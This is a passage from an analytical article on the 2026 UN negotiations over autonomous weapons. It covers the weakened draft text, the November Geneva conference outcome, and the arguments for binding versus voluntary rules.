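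The check could be valuable for attacks on the ground. In the earlier example, a weapon searching the small area matched on average 3.6 tanks and 0.8 other vehicles. If a person reviewed each match and rejected nine in ten of the wrong vehicles but also one in twenty of the tanks, the share of tanks among the remaining matches would rise from 82 to 98 per cent. In the large area, with 80 wrong matches, the share would rise from 4 to 30 per cent, so even a careful reviewer would not make that search acceptable. A reviewer with 20 seconds and no new information would do much worse.

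The Article 57 duty to verify targets still applies with the clause deleted. But Sari and the ICRC disagree about when that duty ends, and the deletion leaves this unresolved. A clear requirement to check each selected target would have settled the question for the weapons it covered.

The adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's expected effects, which preserves part of the idea of predictability. But the loss of "reliably" matters, because a commander could understand that only 4 per cent of a weapon's matches in a district would be tanks, and understanding those odds would not make them good enough. Traceability, meaning the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to strike something, would have helped with attacks such as the one in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had to rely on wreckage.

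Neither government answered the *Post*'s questions about the changes. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. This general position is consistent with removing detailed requirements, but it doesn't explain why Russia objected to requiring that a weapon work reliably.

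### The November conference

States party to the convention met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Support for a treaty had grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Sixty-six of them were parties to the convention, just over half of the 128 that later joined the consensus. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries that favoured negotiating binding rules.

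The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) names seven countries that proposed opening negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed available. The original plan was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, this had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including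 prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the first had been replaced by "elaborate" and the second deleted.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to continue work for two more years, but not to start treaty negotiations. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including Israel, the United States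 and Russia.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably did less harm than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. Even if Russia had accepted "negotiate", it could still have blocked the finished treaty, which would also have needed consensus. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the experts can now spend two years on a document that contains neither.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could adopt rules without Russian or American consent, but those rules would not bind either country unless it joined. In October, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, a large majority of states (163) supported a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. An "instrument" can be a non-binding document, so the vote does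 not show that all 163 want a treaty.

### Binding rules or voluntary ones

Supporters of a treaty think existing law leaves too much undecided. Article 57 requires "everything feasible" but does not specify how large an area or how long a search a user can properly judge in advance. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that without a treaty, countries would adopt a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The very different American and British definitions suggest that this has already happened.

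The ICRC proposes to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict all others. Stop Killer Robots wants much the same, including a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that, before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

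A rule on types of target would also be easier to apply than the present law. A propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature, so the ICRC's proposal would forbid any autonomous weapon from searching for one. A court would not have to establish whether the station supplied an army or how many civilians the attackers expected to be there. But the rule would also forbid some attacks that are lawful now, such as one on a warehouse where an army stores shells.

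Opponents of new binding rules reply that autonomy can protect civilians. American diplomats have argued since 2018 that autonomous functions can reduce civilian harm, for example when a munition destroys itself after failing to find a target. Russia's delegate similarly said in September that these weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harmful effects.

Actual weapons give this some support, since BONUS submunitions are a clear improvement on the grenades that American rockets scattered over Iraq. A machine also has no life to protect. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired partly because they thought a missile was about to kill them, and an unoccupied battery could have waited for another radar reading. A ban in the 1980s on every weapon that selects its own target would have included some of the less harmful weapons.

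But although these examples support having certain autonomous weapons, they don't justify leaving all of them without binding limits. The ICRC's proposal would still allow a shell that searches for tanks for four seconds and a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Armies could also get much of the benefit with a person in charge, because software that spots an ambulance can warn an operator as easily as it can stop a weapon from firing. If jamming cuts the operator's link to the weapon, however, armies would have to choose between attacking without supervision and not attacking.

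The two sides disagree most sharply about weapons that target people. Opponents of the ban can argue that it might lead to more deaths if a machine could recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier does. But no one has shown that a machine can do this, and the sentry robot that could detect raised arms was a long way from it. Without such evidence, it is hard to give this possible benefit much weight against the risk that a weapon will mistake a civilian for a fighter.

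States can revise voluntary rules quickly as the technology changes, and the countries that build most of these weapons are more likely to accept them than binding ones. Russia, the United States, China and Austria all joined the consensus on the September text. The chair stated that a category within which the weapon chooses its targets is not a "specific group", and diplomats can cite that statement against a government that claims otherwise. However, the states that joined the consensus can ignore the text without breaking a treaty, and Türkiye has already declared that the text creates no new obligations.
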